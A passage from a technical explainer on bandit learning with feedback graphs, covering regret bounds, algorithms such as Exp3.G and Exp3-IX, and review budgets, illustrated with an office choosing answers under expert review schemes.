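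The regret figures for the two schemes are not directly comparable, because scheme B's includes the review fees, while under scheme A they cancel out. At a fee of 0.25, a million reviews cost as much as 250,000 completely wrong answers, and scheme A's figure of 2,240 includes none of that cost. Converted back to the office's units, scheme B's regret is 17,100 × 1.25, or about 21,400. This is higher than scheme A's, but scheme B is probably much cheaper to run.

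These figures can be used to compare designs but not to forecast a total. For scheme A, Mannor and Shamir's lower bound with explicit constants is only about 134. *On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound that works out at about 14,900. For scheme B, Alon and colleagues prove that every weakly observable graph has a regret of at least $T^{2/3}/8$, which is 1,250 here.

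The direction of the links inside a group can matter more than their number. If only the longest answer in each group covers the material of the other seven, and those seven have nothing in common, each group is a star with self-loops. Then α is 35 and scheme A's rate is about 5,900, hardly better than without sharing. If the eight answers are instead nested, so that each contains all the shorter ones, any two answers in a group are linked, though only in one direction. This brings α back to 5 and the rate to 2,240. Scheme B has the same rate in all these cases, because reviewing the longest answer always reveals the whole group.

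One gap in the records can undo the gain from sharing under scheme A. Suppose experts score every kind of answer except one, which they score only when they review another answer from its group. The action for that kind loses its self-loop, and only seven of the other 39 actions reveal its loss. The graph becomes weakly observable with δ = 1, and the rate rises from 2,240 to 10,000. That is more than the 6,300 the office would face with complete records and no sharing.

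### Computing the two numbers

Finding α or δ exactly for an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the graph grows. Even approximating α is NP-hard in the worst case, as Mannor and Shamir note. Review schemes are usually more orderly than the worst case, though, and a designer can often bound α from both sides by inspection. The size of any set of unlinked actions is a lower bound. If the actions are split into groups in which every pair is linked, the number of groups is an upper bound, because an unlinked set can contain at most one action from each group. In scheme A both bounds are 5.

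A greedy method gives a usable estimate of δ. The designer picks the action that reveals the most uncovered losses, crosses those losses off and repeats until none remain. In *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback*, Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2014) point out that finding the smallest set of actions that reveals every loss is the same as the set cover problem, for which the greedy set is at most 1 + ln K times the size of the smallest one. With 40 losses to cover, it is at most 4.7 times the size. Since the regret grows only with the cube root of the number of covering actions, using the greedy set multiplies the regret by at most about 1.7.

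A linear programme can do better by dropping the requirement that each action is either in the covering set or out of it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Bandits with Graph Feedback*, give every action i a weight $x_i$ between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\delta^* = \min \sum_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i:\, i \to j} x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every action } j \text{ without a self-loop.}$$

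They call the result the *fractional weak domination number*. Standard software finds it quickly, and it is never larger than δ.

Suppose there are three unread answers and three kinds of review, each of which reveals a different pair of answers. Covering all three answers takes two reviews, so δ is 2. Giving each review a weight of 1/2 also satisfies the constraints, and the weights add up to δ* = 1.5. The learner can use these weights to divide its checks. If it uses the three reviews equally often, it sees each answer in two thirds of its checks. If it alternates between two reviews, it sees two of the answers only half the time.

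Every linear programme has a dual, which here shows when a review plan cannot be improved. In the simplest case, the designer looks for a set of answers such that no single action reveals two of them. Each answer in the set needs its own review, so the size of the set is a lower bound on δ*. In scheme B, one serving action from each of the five groups forms such a set, so δ* is at least 5. Five reviews are enough to cover everything, so δ and δ* are both exactly 5.

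Chen and colleagues also correct a small flaw in the original definition of δ. A set that reveals all weakly observable actions can still miss a strongly observable action that has no self-loop, so they require the set to cover every action without a self-loop. This changes δ by at most one and does not affect the rates.

### Refinements since the first results

**From groups to unlinked sets.** Mannor and Shamir's first algorithm divides the actions into cliques, groups in which every action reveals every other, and its regret depends on the number of cliques. That number is never smaller than α and can be much larger. If links appear at random with a fixed probability, α grows only with the logarithm of K, while the number of cliques grows almost as fast as K itself. When all links run both ways, the regret of their second algorithm depends on α instead. For one-way links, their bound still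 depended on the number of cliques, and they conjectured that α was the wrong measure there.

The 2014 paper showed that α is the right measure, up to logarithmic factors, provided the learner sees the graph before it chooses. This result makes nested answers worth having. No two nested answers reveal each other, so scheme A with nested groups would still consist of 40 cliques, and the older bound would be no better than it is without sharing.

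Zhang and colleagues recently made the same improvement to bounds that depend on how good the best action is. They prove a regret bound of order √(αL*) + α for strongly observable graphs, again up to logarithms, where L* is the total loss of the best action. Earlier bounds of this kind had the number of cliques in place of α. If the best of the forty answers had a total loss of 50,000 over a million requests, the rate for scheme A would fall from 2,240 to about 500. A similar drop isn't guaranteed for scheme B, because earlier work showed that a standard bound in terms of L* is impossible for weakly observable graphs.

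The rate √(αT) can be too pessimistic for short runs, where T is below α³. In a graph where one action reveals the losses of 1,000 others, the formula gives a regret of about 31,600 over a million rounds. A learner can achieve a regret of order 10,000 by playing the revealing action for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then settling on the action that looks best. Kocák and Carpentier derive a rate that holds for every T when all actions have self-loops. For any set of candidates that might contain the best action, they work out which ones the learner should observe by playing other candidates and which by playing more informative actions from outside the set. The hardest set determines the rate.

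The office would rarely notice the difference. If each of its five groups were a star with one revealing answer and seven others, accepting losses on the revealing answers to learn about the others would improve the rate only below about 5 × 7³ = 1,715 requests. Kocák and Carpentier's result identifies the right rate for short runs, but the bound for their algorithm is too loose to give an office a useful limit on its losses. It includes a constant of 240,000, which alone makes the bound larger than T for any run shorter than about 57 billion rounds.

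**The logarithmic factor.** Full information has a factor of √(ln K) in its rate and bandit feedback has none, so the factor must disappear somewhere in between. For strongly observable graphs whose links run both ways, Eldowa and colleagues prove an upper bound of order

$$\sqrt{\alpha T\,\bigl(1 + \ln(K/\alpha)\bigr)},$$

which matches the known rates at both ends. They also prove a lower bound of order √(αT ln K / ln α) for α above 1, using an adversary that draws the graphs at random along with the losses. For most values of α the two bounds still differ.

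This factor reduces the benefit of sharing. Without groups, scheme A has α = K and the logarithm vanishes. With groups of eight, the upper bound multiplies the rate by √(1 + ln 8), or about 1.75, so the saving that the theory can guarantee, still ignoring constants, falls from 2.8 to about 1.6 times. For scheme B, He and Zhang's result removes the logarithm from the rate without sharing, but the general bound with sharing keeps a factor of (ln 80)^(1/3), so the guaranteed saving falls from 2 to about 1.2 times. The true savings may lie anywhere between these figures and the ones in the table.

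**Fractional domination.** Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order $(\delta^* \ln K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for weakly observable graphs, replacing δ with the smaller δ*. The two can differ by a factor of order ln K, so overlapping reviews may be worth more than the number of covering actions suggests. For some graphs, including trees and graphs where only a limited number of actions reveal each loss, their lower bound is within a factor of $(\ln K)^{1/3}$ of the upper bound. He and Zhang removed the logarithm from the upper bound for graphs with a limited number of links into each action, which closes the gap for cycles. On some other graphs, the logarithm is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues show that the rate must include the factor $(\ln K)^{1/3}$ when every review reveals every unread answer and there are about as many reviews as unread answers.

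Lee and Yoo (2026), in *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits*, obtain the same dependence on δ* and T with an algorithm that needs little computation per round, but their bound has a larger power of the logarithm. When the losses come from a fixed distribution with a single best action, the same algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, in proportion to δ*/Δ², where Δ is the best action's lead over the runner-up. An office with one clearly superior kind of answer could therefore do much better than the $T^{2/3}$ rate, which allows for the worst possible losses.

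## Choosing and running a learning algorithm

The office still needs a program that attains the minimax rates. Exp3.G, the algorithm behind Alon and colleagues' upper bounds, takes only a few lines of code. Most later algorithms change one or two of its steps.

### Exp3.G step by step

Exp3.G keeps an estimate of every action's total loss and turns these estimates into probabilities. The user supplies the feedback graph, a learning rate η, an exploration rate ρ and an exploration set U, whose actions the algorithm keeps trying even when their estimated losses are high. Each round has five steps.

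1. Give each action a weight that shrinks exponentially with its estimated total loss so far, $\hat L_{t-1}(i)$, and scale the weights to add up to 1:

$$q_t(i) = \frac{\exp(-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(i))}{\sum_j \exp(-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(j))}.$$

2. Reserve a share ρ of the probability for exploration and divide it evenly over U. An action in U then has probability $p_t(i) = (1-\rho)\,q_t(i) + \rho/|U|$, and any other action has $(1-\rho)\,q_t(i)$.

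3. Draw an action from these probabilities, play it and record the losses it reveals.

4. For each action, add up the probabilities of all the actions that link to it. This gives the chance $P_t(i)$ of observing its loss. Divide each recorded loss by that chance, and estimate every other loss as zero:

$$P_t(i) = \sum_{j:\, j \to i} p_t(j), \qquad \hat\ell_t(i) = \begin{cases} \ell_t(i)/P_t(i) & \text{if the learner observed it,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

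5. Add the estimates to the running totals.

The division in step 4 makes the estimates correct on average. A loss that the learner sees in three rounds out of ten is multiplied by 10/3 when it appears and counted as zero otherwise. Without the division, answers whose losses the learner rarely sees would have small estimated totals and look better than they are.

### One round by hand

Suppose the office has four answers in two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and an expert who grades one answer also grades the other in its group. The probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and to keep the arithmetic short there is no exploration. The learner sees the losses of answers 1 and 2 whenever it sends either of them, so their chance of observation is 0.7. For answers 3 and 4 it is 0.3. The draw falls on answer 3, which the expert grades at 0.6, with 0.3 for answer 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the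 update is:

| Answer | Probability | Chance of observation | Observed loss | Estimate | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | none | 0 | 0.419 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | none | 0 | 0.314 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.172 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.095 |

Answers 1 and 2 gain probability although nobody graded them. They lose it again in rounds where the expert does grade them.

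The price of dividing is noise. The estimate for answer 3 is 2.0 in 30 percent of such rounds and 0 in the rest, although the true loss is 0.6. Under bandit feedback it would be 3.0 in 20 percent of rounds. The average square of an estimate is at most $1/P_t(i)$, and the noise matters in proportion to the action's probability. The total is therefore at most

$$\sum_i \frac{p_t(i)}{P_t(i)} = \frac{0.4}{0.7} + \frac{0.3}{0.7} + \frac{0.2}{0.3} + \frac{0.1}{0.3} = 2.$$

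Under bandit feedback each term is 1, so the sum is 4. Under full information it is 1.

This sum determines the regret. If it never exceeds Q and every action has a self-loop, the standard analysis of exponential weights gives a regret of at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \eta\, Q\, T.$$

The first term is the regret from learning slowly and the second is the regret from noise. The best learning rate makes them equal, which gives $2\sqrt{QT \ln K}$. Under bandit feedback Q is K, and with separate groups it is the number of groups, whatever the probabilities.

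For scheme A, in which experts judge every answer and the 40 kinds form five groups, Q is 5. The bound over a million requests is about 8,600, compared with 24,300 without sharing. It is also lower than the 14,900 from Eldowa and colleagues' general theorem, which has to hold for every two-way strongly observable graph with the same α.

### Why α replaces K

The sum is at most α in any graph where all links run both ways and every action has a self-loop. To see why, take the action with the smallest chance of observation, $P$. Its neighbours each have a chance of at least $P$, and the probabilities of playing the action or one of its neighbours add up to exactly $P$, so their terms add up to at most 1. Remove them all and repeat with the remaining actions. The actions chosen this way have no links between them, so there are at most α of them, and each accounts for at most 1 of the sum.

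This argument fails when links are one-way. Suppose four answers are nested, so that choosing one reveals it and all the shorter ones, and the probabilities of choosing them, from shortest to longest, are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Their chances of being observed are then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Dividing each probability by the corresponding chance of observation and adding the results gives 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5, although α is 1. With K nested answers and the same halving pattern, the sum is (K + 1)/2.

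The pattern needs extremely small probabilities, however. For graphs with all self-loops, Alon and colleagues prove that if every probability is at least $p_{\min}$, which must be below 1/2, then

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{P_i} \le 4\alpha \ln \frac{4K}{\alpha\, p_{\min}}.$$

A little exploration keeps the logarithm moderate. The lemma gives the right rate, but its constant is loose. For scheme A, its upper bound on the sum is nearly 300, while the true value is always 5, so a designer with a simple graph is better off computing the sum directly.

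### Settings for strongly and weakly observable graphs

The recommended settings differ between the two classes. In both, ρ is never more than 1/2.

| | Strongly observable | Weakly observable |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration set U | all actions | δ actions that reveal every action without a self-loop |
| Exploration rate ρ | $1/\sqrt{\alpha T}$ | $(\delta \ln K / T)^{1/3}$ |
| Learning rate η | $2\rho$ | $\rho^2/\delta$ |
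| Order of the regret bound | $\sqrt{\alpha T}\,\ln(KT)$ | $(\delta \ln K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$ |
| Exploration in a million requests | about 450 (scheme A) | about 28,000 (scheme B) |

In strongly observable graphs, exploration also helps with actions that have no self-loop. If the learner plays such an action in 99 percent of rounds, it observes the action's loss in only 1 percent, and the action's term in the noise sum is 99. Subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the exponential weights unchanged, and Alon and colleagues use this to multiply the action's term by 1 − q, here 0.01, which reduces it to about 1. Their argument requires that no estimate for such an action exceed 1/η, which uniform exploration guarantees.

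In weakly observable graphs, the observations come from exploration. Dividing exploration evenly over δ covering actions gives every action without a self-loop at least a ρ/δ chance of being observed. In scheme B, where the office sends answers unread or pays for a review, the settings balance the guarantee's terms for exploration, slow learning and noise at about 28,000 each. The review actions, which have self-loops, add less than 1,000. The guarantee is therefore about 85,000, five times the 17,100 that the rate gives without constants and logarithms.

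Exp3.G also makes reviews outside the 28,000 exploring rounds. It starts with equal weights on 40 serving and 40 review actions, so half of its early choices are reviews. With a fee of 0.25, each review action has a loss 0.2 higher than the matching serving action. By a rough calculation, the algorithm makes about 22,000 additional reviews before this difference brings the review actions' weights close to zero.

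### Exploring without exploration rounds

Exp3-IX drops the exploration step and changes the loss estimates instead. It draws actions directly from the exponential weights and divides each observed loss by $P_t(i) + \rho$ rather than $P_t(i)$, which Kocák, Neu and colleagues call *implicit exploration* (*Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, 2026, first published in 2014).

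With ρ = 0.05, the estimate for answer 3 in the worked example falls from 2.0 to about 1.7. Its average is then 0.51, which is 14 percent below the true value of 0.6. For answers 1 and 2, which the expert sees more often, the average is only 7 percent too low. Rarely observed answers therefore look slightly better than they are, which keeps their probabilities higher. No estimate can exceed 1/ρ, here 20, which limits how much a single unlucky draw can count against an answer.

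The bias is harmless because its direction and size are known. It never makes the best action look worse on average, and it distorts the learner's estimate of its own loss by at most ρ times the noise sum, or 0.1 in the example. The algorithm also lowers ρ during the run.

Exp3-IX needs much less preparation than its predecessor for one-way links, Exp3-DOM, which had to see the graph before every draw and find a covering set in every round. Exp3-IX uses the graph only afterwards, to compute the estimates, and the graph may change from round to round. The user does not have to know α or T either, because the algorithm sets both its rates from the noise sums $Q_s$ of earlier rounds:

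$$\eta_t = \rho_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{K + \sum_{s<t} Q_s}}.$$

For scheme A, the guarantee is about 17,200, twice the bound for a learner that knows T and Q in advance. Valko adds that Exp3-IX achieves the rate of $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability as well as on average.

Kocák and colleagues use the motivating example of a service that assigns news feeds to subscribers before it knows what the feeds will contain. It learns later which feeds carried the same story. Similarly, an office could send an answer and then find out which other answers gave the same advice. But to compute $P_t(i)$, the office has to know every action that would have revealed the loss, including those it didn't take.

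Exp3-IX assumes that the learner always sees its own loss, so it suits scheme A but not scheme B, where unread answers reveal nothing.

### When losses come from fixed distributions

Exp3.G and Exp3-IX allow for losses that follow no pattern. If each action's losses come from a fixed distribution, the learner can estimate each action's average loss and stop trying actions that are clearly worse. How quickly it can do so depends on each action's *gap* Δ, the difference between its average loss and that of the best action.

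*Elimination* methods keep a list of candidates and a confidence interval for each one's average loss. *Feedback graph regret bounds for Thompson Sampling and UCB* (Lykouris, Tardos and Wali, 2019) analyses a version for two-way links. The learner picks candidates that are not linked to each other until every other candidate on the list is linked to one of them. It plays each pick once, which reveals the losses of all the candidates. It then removes any candidate whose whole interval lies above another's, and repeats.

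For scheme A, with a 1 percent chance that any interval ever fails, the interval after N observations is the observed average plus or minus about $\sqrt{11.4/N}$. If every other answer has a gap of 0.1, the intervals typically separate after about 4,600 observations. Each pass takes five requests, one per group, so the learner identifies the best answer after about 23,000 requests. Its regret by then is at most 2,300, compared with about 17,800 without sharing. In both cases, regret stops growing once the learner has identified the best answer.

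In general, the regret is at most of order

$$\max_I \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\ln^2 T}{\Delta_i},$$

where I ranges over all sets of unlinked actions that are worse than the best.

*Confidence-bound* methods do not work in passes. UCB-N always plays the action whose confidence interval has the lowest lower bound, either because its average loss is low or because the learner knows little about it. Each observation narrows the interval of the action observed. Thompson sampling, a related randomised method, draws a plausible average loss for each action and plays the action with the lowest draw.

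Lykouris and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for both, although neither uses the graph to choose actions. Their proof sorts the learner's choices into layers, placing each chosen action in the lowest layer where it has no neighbour and does not already appear, so no two actions in a layer are linked. The learner must have observed an action at least 99 times before the proof places it in layer 100. The learner is very unlikely to choose an action with gap Δ after observing it about $\ln T/\Delta^2$ times, so the action appears in only about that many layers.

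Ignoring the graph can still increase regret substantially. Suppose the longest answer in a group of eight reveals the other seven, each of which reveals only itself and the longest. One of the seven is best, and the other six have a gap of 0.1. Ruling out each of the six takes $1/0.1^2 = 100$ observations, leaving out logarithms. Playing them separately adds 6 × 100 × 0.1 = 60 to the regret. If the longest answer also has a gap of 0.1, playing it 100 times reveals everything and adds only 10. If its gap is 0.8, this adds 80, and playing the six separately is better.

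In *Stochastic Online Learning with Feedback Graphs*, Marinov, Mohri and Zimmert find the best plan with a linear programme. It minimises $\sum_i x_i \Delta_i$, where $x_i$ is the number of times the learner plays action i, subject to observing every inferior action at least $1/\Delta_i^2$ times. Because the learner doesn't know the gaps $\Delta_i$, their algorithm works in phases, first ruling out actions with large gaps and then solving a new programme for gaps half the size. They also show that the programme's value does not fully determine the regret in shorter runs. On some graphs, the regret from discovering the gaps dominates for a very long time.

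All these methods assume that the distributions stay the same. Suppose elimination removes an answer with a gap of 0.1, and after 200,000 requests a rule change makes that answer better than the surviving one by 0.2. The learner never sends it again, so its regret after a million requests is about 140,000. Castiglioni and colleagues' method for handling inferred losses also uses confidence bounds, so their guarantee depends on the same assumption.

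### Algorithms for stable and changing losses

*Best-of-both-worlds* algorithms have a worst-case guarantee and a better one for losses drawn from fixed distributions, without being told which case applies. *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda, 2022) achieves this for strongly observable graphs by changing only the learning and exploration rates of Exp3.G. While the weights are spread over many actions, both rates fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. If almost all the weight settles on one action early on, they fall roughly in proportion to $1/t$, so total exploration grows only with $\ln T$.

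The proof combines an upper and a lower bound on the regret. Let M be the expected number of rounds in which the learner does not play the best action. Leaving out constants, the regret is at most $B\sqrt{M}$, where B depends on α and logarithmic factors. Since M cannot exceed T, this gives the worst-case rate. If the losses come from fixed distributions and the best action leads by at least Δ, each of the M rounds adds at least Δ to the regret, so the regret is at least ΔM. Together, the bounds imply that $\sqrt{M}$ is at most B/Δ, so the regret is at most $B^2/\Delta$.

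Here $B^2$ is of order $\alpha \ln^3 T$. With α = 5, a lead of 0.1 and a million requests, the second guarantee is about 130,000, ignoring constants, so it is of little use to the office. Ito and colleagues note that Rouyer and others independently obtained $\ln^2 T$ for graphs with all self-loops, which lowers the figure to about 9,500. Ito and colleagues' algorithm also covers graphs without self-loops and tampered losses. If the tampering changes the losses by C in total, the bound grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{C}$.

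For weakly observable graphs, the same paper gives a regret of order $\delta \ln^2 T/\Delta^2$ for fixed distributions, plus a smaller term for actions outside the covering set's reach. The algorithm must solve an optimisation problem every round to find its probabilities. In November 2026, Lee and Yoo published a method with similar guarantees that avoids this step.

Their method is a form of *follow-the-perturbed-leader*. It subtracts a random amount from each action's estimated total loss and plays the action with the lowest result. This replaces the draw in Exp3.G, but it creates a difficulty in step 4, because the algorithm never computes the probabilities by which it should divide. Lee and Yoo treat two kinds of action differently:

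- For actions without self-loops, the algorithm uses only the losses it sees in exploration rounds, where it knows the chance of observation, and discards the rest.
- For actions with self-loops, it redraws the random amounts until the same action wins again. The number of redraws indicates how unlikely the action was. A shortcut keeps the expected number of redraws to at most 1 + ln K.

The time per round of Lee and Yoo's algorithm grows with K ln K, regardless of the number of links, whereas Exp3.G can need K² additions to compute the chances of observation. That is only 6,400 additions for scheme B's 80 actions, so the difference matters only with far more actions. In Lee and Yoo's own timings, Exp3.G was still the fastest method, and their algorithm was the fastest of the best-of-both-worlds algorithms for moderate and large K.

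They also compared regret on a ring of eight actions, where each action revealed its two neighbours and only three revealed themselves. Over 10,000 rounds, the version with the settings from the proofs performed about as well as the existing algorithms. Multiplying the exploration constants by 0.1, which keeps the order of the guarantee, gave lower regret than any of them with both fixed and changing losses. Another variant did better still, but the proofs may not cover the way it limits exploration.

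### When the best action has little loss

*Small-loss* bounds, which depend on the best action's total loss L*, are possible because a loss of zero adds no noise, however rarely the learner observes it. If L* is close to zero and the learner mostly plays the best action, the noise should stay low.

Ordinary exploration is a problem because it can add a loss of up to 1 per round even when the best action has no loss. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 instead plays an action less often if it would rarely observe that action's loss. It multiplies each action's weight by a factor close to $P/(P+\eta)$, where $P$ is the probability of observing the action's loss, and then rescales the weights. This changes $P$, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until the probabilities settle. For scheme A, their limit is about 15,000 repetitions per request, which a computer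 can do in a fraction of a second.

If the best of the forty answers has an average loss of 0.01 over a million requests, its total loss L* is 10,000 and the algorithm's rate, $\sqrt{\alpha L^*} + \alpha$, is $\sqrt{5 \times 10{,}000} + 5 \approx 229$. The worst-case rate is about ten times as high. The guaranteed improvement is smaller. With the theorem's constants and the best learning rate, the bound is about 4,700, compared with 8,600 for ordinary exponential weights. A version that restarts with new settings when its guesses prove wrong has the same rate without requiring L* or α in advance.

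Lee, Luo and Zhang (2020) rule out such bounds for weakly observable graphs in *A Closer Look at Small-loss Bounds for Bandits with Graph Feedback*. They prove that any algorithm whose regret is constant, up to logarithmic factors, whenever L* is 0 must have nearly linear regret for some other losses. Their proof uses the fact that every weakly observable graph contains two actions, neither of which reveals the loss of the first when played.

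Scheme B shows the problem. Suppose one unread answer is perfect and another has an average loss of 0.0005, while each review adds a loss of at least 0.2. If a small-loss bound limits the regret to 20, the learner can make at most 100 reviews in a million requests and must send the perfect answer almost every time. In some stretch of 5,000 requests, it has at least an even chance of making no reviews. If the perfect answer becomes completely wrong for that stretch, the learner loses about 1,900 on average before anyone notices. The second answer would have lost only 500 over the whole million, so the regret is about 1,400, nearly three times L*.

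Lee and colleagues offer two partial substitutes. The first replaces T in the $T^{2/3}$ rate with the average total loss of the covering actions. This helps little in scheme B, where the fee alone makes that total at least 200,000. The second keeps the regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ when the best action has a self-loop. In scheme B, the best action never has one, because only review actions have self-loops and sending the same answer unread is always cheaper. This second result is more useful to an office that routinely grades most kinds of answer and leaves only a few unread.

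### Which algorithm suits which scheme

| Situation | Suitable algorithm |
|---|---|
| The learner always sees its own loss, and the links may change or become known only afterwards | Exp3-IX |
| Strongly observable graph with some self-loops missing | Exp3.G, exploring all actions |
| Weakly observable graph, such as unread answers with paid reviews | Exp3.G, exploring a covering set |
| Losses from fixed distributions, two-way links and all self-loops | Elimination or UCB-N, or Marinov and colleagues' linear programme if a few actions reveal many others |
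| Losses that may or may not be stable | Ito and colleagues' algorithms, or Lee and Yoo's for a weakly observable graph with very many actions |
| Strongly observable graph and a nearly perfect best action | Zhang and colleagues' algorithm |

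## Setting the review budget and the pace of changes

An office that learns from expert reviews has to decide how many to pay for and how often to change its answers in response. If it buys too few reviews, it keeps sending a poor answer, but each extra review adds a fee. Each change also makes work for staff, who have to update letters, guidance and training.

### Regret with a fixed number of reviews

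In label-efficient prediction, the learner may ask for the outcome, which reveals all K losses, in at most n of the T rounds. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds for this game. The best achievable regret is of order

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{n}}.$$

The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* gives a simple algorithm that attains this rate. In each round, it observes the outcome independently with probability n/T. When it does, it divides each loss by n/T and updates exponential weights, much as Exp3.G does. Otherwise, the weights stay the same. The algorithm observes n outcomes on average, and its regret is at most $T\sqrt{2 \ln K / n}$.

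Dividing this bound by T shows that the average regret per round depends on the number of reviews but not on the number of requests. If one review could score all 40 kinds of answer, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.05 would take about 2,950 reviews, whether the office handled 100,000 requests or ten million. Similarly, the sample an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the country.

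No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With two actions, every learner has a regret of at least $0.14\,T/\sqrt{n}$ on some sequence of outcomes, so 10,000 reviews cannot guarantee a regret below 1,400 over a million requests. The textbook's guarantee improves when the best action has little loss. If the best of the 40 answers has an average loss of 0.01, the rate for 10,000 reviews falls from about 19,000 to about 6,000, ignoring constants.

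The coin may come up heads more often than planned, so an office that can do at most 10,000 reviews should aim for about 9,700, which keeps the chance of exceeding the limit below 1 percent. A service with no end date can run the algorithm in periods that double in length, with a new coin for each. The algorithm's average regret still tends to zero if the number of reviews grows only slightly faster than $\ln T \cdot \ln \ln T$, so the share of requests that experts read can also shrink towards zero.

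### Why chance should pick the requests

A fixed review schedule can fail completely. Suppose an office receives a million requests, has two kinds of answer to send, and has experts review every hundredth request. The first kind is right only on the reviewed requests, and the second is right only on the others. All 10,000 reviews then favour the first kind, which is wrong on 990,000 requests, although always sending the second kind would have been wrong on only 10,000.

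Real patterns are milder but can have the same effect. For example, if experts always sample from Monday morning's queue, they learn mostly about requests sent over the weekend. A coin flip gives every request the same chance of review, so the reviewed requests represent the rest on average, whatever the pattern.

Nobody who can affect an answer's quality should know the result of the toss in advance, because the proof assumes that the losses are fixed before the learner decides whether to ask. Staff who know that an expert will read a letter may take more care over it, and its grade would then be a poor guide to the quality of letters that no expert reads.

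*Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (2023) presents an algorithm that varies the chance of review from round to round. In a simulation with 50,000 rounds and 225 prediction rules, the algorithm's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner that saw every label, and the number of labels it requested grew more slowly than the number of rounds. This saving depends on the data, and the lower bound still applies in the worst case.

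### What shared reviews save

In scheme B, where the office sends answers unread or pays for a review, a review reveals the losses of only one group of eight answers out of 40. The label-efficient bound does not directly cover this case. The following rough calculation, which is not a published theorem, extends the bound to it, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Let δ be the number of different reviews needed to cover every answer. If the office spreads n reviews evenly over them, experts see each answer's loss n/δ times. The office's estimate of an average loss is then typically off by about $\sqrt{\delta/n}$, and an error of that size on each of T requests adds up to $T\sqrt{\delta/n}$. With a fee of c per review, the total cost is about

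$$c\,n + T\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{n}}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best number of reviews:

$$n^* = \delta^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{2c}\right)^{2/3}.$$

A fee of 1 means that a review costs as much as one completely wrong answer. With groups of eight, δ is 5, and without sharing it is 40. For a million requests, the formula gives:

| Fee per review | Reviews with groups | Reviews without sharing | Total cost with groups | Total cost without sharing |
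|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27,100 | 54,300 | 20,400 | 40,700 |
| 1 | 10,800 | 21,500 | 32,300 | 64,600 |
| 4 | 4,300 | 8,500 | 51,300 | 102,600 |

Sharing lets each review cover eight times as many answers, but it only halves the best number of reviews because the office uses part of the gain to learn more accurately. At a fee of 1, its typical error falls from 0.043 to 0.022. If it accepted an error of 0.043, it would need only 2,700 reviews instead of 21,500, an eightfold saving. An office with a fixed accuracy target therefore saves far more reviews than one that minimises its total cost.

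At the best budget, fees make up a third of the total cost and losses from estimation errors make up the rest. An office that spends more on reviews than it loses through poor answer choices is probably reviewing too much. The budget doesn't have to be exact. Buying half the best number of reviews raises the total cost by 11 percent, and buying twice the best number raises it by 14 percent. A fee estimate that is wrong by a factor of two adds only about 6 percent.

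The best budget also grows more slowly than the workload. Ten million requests would justify about 50,000 reviews at a fee of 1, so the reviewed share would fall from 1.1 to 0.5 percent.

The formula may need two adjustments. In scheme B, the claimant receives the answer that the expert grades, which may be worse than the one the office would otherwise have sent. The fee in the formula should include that extra loss, unless experts grade drafts that nobody receives. Including the factor $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$ from the label-efficient bound would also roughly double the recommended number of reviews, both with and without groups, so the ratio between the two numbers would stay the same.

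### Models in which the learner pays for observations

Seldin and colleagues introduced a similar trade-off in 2014, called bandits with paid observations. In each round the learner chooses an action and, separately, a set of actions whose losses it will observe, paying a fee for each. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) reports that Seldin and colleagues proved a lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for the adversarial case. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) explains that this problem is linked to feedback graphs because paying to observe losses plays the same part in the analysis as forced exploration.

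Later models change other parts of the set-up. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the learner also sees a description of each case before it chooses, and the losses depend linearly on that description. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the only reward the learner can pay to see is that of the action it has just taken, and the rewards come from fixed distributions.

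All of these models have a separate fee for each observed loss, so they correspond to the column without sharing. When one review reveals eight losses for a fee of 1, each loss costs 1/8. The office then buys four times as many losses, about 86,000 instead of 21,500, but needs half as many reviews.

A review can also be worth more if the expert corrects the answer before it goes out. Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, study a learner that can ask up to n times for the best action in the current round and then play it. Their motivating example is content moderation, where human reviewers are scarce. If the learner sees losses only in the rounds where it asks, the best achievable regret is of order

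$$\min\left(\frac{T}{\sqrt{n}},\ \frac{T^2}{n^2}\right).$$

The second term is smaller once n exceeds $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for a million requests. With 40,000 reviews, the rate is 625, compared with 5,000 for ordinary label-efficient prediction. The improvement comes from rounds with negative regret, where the expert's choice beats the best single answer. This happens often when different requests need different answers. If one answer is best almost everywhere, corrections gain little, but the learner can identify that answer more easily.

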